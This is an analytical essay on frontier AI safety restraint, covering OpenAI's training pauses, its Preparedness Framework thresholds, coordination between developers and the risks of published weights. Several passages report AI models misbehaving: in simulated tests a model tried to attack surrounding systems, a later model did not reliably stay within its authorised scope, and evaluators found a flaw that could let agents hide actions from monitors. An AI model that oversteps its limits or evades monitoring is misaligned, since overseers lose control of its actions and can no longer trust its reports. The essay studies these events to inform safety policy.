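| What OpenAI held back | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run restarted under new requirements |
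| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Both resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date announced | OpenAI shelved the release |

These delays count against the idea that competition always removes a safeguard that puts a developer at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Each time work resumed, it had more protection than before. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangement as an offline world in which models train and take tests.

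The pauses were also short, and they followed incidents. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but that "neither is stopping". The repairs may also be incomplete. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

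OpenAI also judged its own compliance. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. Such a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI said on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, and it continued some smaller-scale work on the model. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient. That sequence can satisfy the rule, but OpenAI alone decided when the model had reached the threshold and when the safeguards were adequate.

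Astra's results show that a safeguard can improve along with a dangerous capability. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests that used known tricks to get past refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

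The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, seems to have done worse. Reuters reported that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If those tests resemble the ones the previous version passed, the model line lost a safeguard from one version to the next, and a check before release kept that version from customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, presents the decision to hold the model back as part of how the company paces its releases.

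Anthropic has also been more cautious than its revised policy requires. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic told TechCrunch it was delaying the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and that the delay had nothing to do with any incident. A company that drops a promise to pause can therefore still slow down, but nobody can hold it to doing so.

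### Restraint as a problem of coordination

Whether such restraint can last depends on what each developer expects the others to do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself here, says people often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. He thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does too.

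In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if both go slowly. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to the country and a world it leads is worth 1. If the competitor goes slowly, racing is worth 0.5 and going slowly is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared world, so going slowly is better as long as the shared world is worth more than 0.56. If the competitor races, going slowly is worth at most 0.4, and racing is better. Both going slowly and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one the countries reach can depend on what each expects the other to do.

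Carlsmith warns that this fails if one side doubts the danger, because that side will race regardless. He adds that a developer slowing down alone can either "burn a lead", using its advantage for safety work without falling behind, or drop out of the race. The policy Semafor described would allow Anthropic only the first option. A lead also gives a developer little time when everyone else is racing.

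The companies have since asked for common rules. In its November proposal, OpenAI suggests industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) summarises the argument that common standards would let a developer be careful without falling behind competitors. The proposal is an attempt to make developers expect restraint from one another.

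The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, that laboratories would struggle to compare theirs, and that the proposal doesn't settle how it would be enforced. In the racing model, publishing progress without a binding agreement could increase the risk, because teams that know their rivals are close have more reason to skimp on safety.

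### Withheld, removed and published capabilities

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added monitoring and limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. None of these measures removed the dangerous skill from the model's weights. On 5 November, the company announced another model, GPT-6 Cyber, which its *Safety* page describes as "advancing the frontier of aligned cybersecurity agents". Defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, so the skill has paying customers and OpenAI has little reason to delete it.

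Withholding a capability is reversible by design, since the developer can widen access by changing settings. An attacker may also find a way through. If each attempt to get past Astra's trained refusals had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. OpenAI adds other layers of defence for this reason. A capability can also spread to other models through permitted answers. Lermen cites work by Kaunismaa and colleagues, who found that open models became more capable of dangerous chemistry after training on a safeguarded model's answers about chemistry.

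A developer can switch off a model that it keeps on its own computers, but it loses that option once it publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy the weights, run the model without contacting the developer and train away its refusals. Classifiers and monitors on the developer's computers don't come with the weights, and later safety improvements reach only the copies whose owners install them.

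A developer can take down its official copy of published weights, but recalling the model would require everyone else who has a copy to delete it. If 10,000 people have a copy and each has a 99.9% chance of deleting it, the chance that all of them do is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A dangerous capability in published weights is therefore nearly certain to persist. Stolen weights pose the same problem, which is one reason OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra.

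### Breeding, competition or a mixture

People made every decision in this record deliberately, so the record does not show blind selection. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that commercial pressure has pushed companies towards better alignment, because they need it to release new models. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra supports this argument. Law adds to the pressure, since OpenAI now ties its safety practices to California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

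But competition affects which safeguards developers are willing to keep. Anthropic gave it as a reason for withdrawing a promise, and OpenAI made it a condition under which it may relax its requirements. Companies have favored safety when failures were visible or hurt customers, but competition limits how much delay each company will accept. Neither customers nor competitors give a developer much reason to remove a useful but dangerous skill, because customers want capable models and competitors supply them.

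Tracking safeguards across the next few generations of models could show which force is stronger. An observer would first list the safeguards in use today, such as monitoring every run with tools, training without internet access, testing alignment before internal use and limiting access to advanced cyber skills. For each new model, the observer would then record which safeguards the developer kept, dropped or restored, and what happened just before each change.

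If developers are selecting for safety, we would expect them to drop a safeguard mainly when tests show that something better has replaced it, and to delay unsafe models even when they are behind. If competition dominates, we would expect them to drop safeguards after rivals release stronger models, and to pause for less time as their leads shrink. Under Rasmussen's drift, safeguards would weaken during long periods without incidents, whatever rivals are doing.

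The record of which safeguards are kept or dropped has to be long, and outsiders have to check it. If an observer followed 20 safeguards through four generations and saw no losses, the true rate of loss could still be as high as 3.7% per generation, even if the observations were independent. Safeguards at one company tend to be kept or dropped together, so the uncertainty would be larger. A developer's statement that a safeguard is in force would not be enough, because the weakness that METR and Redwood found was in monitoring that OpenAI already had.
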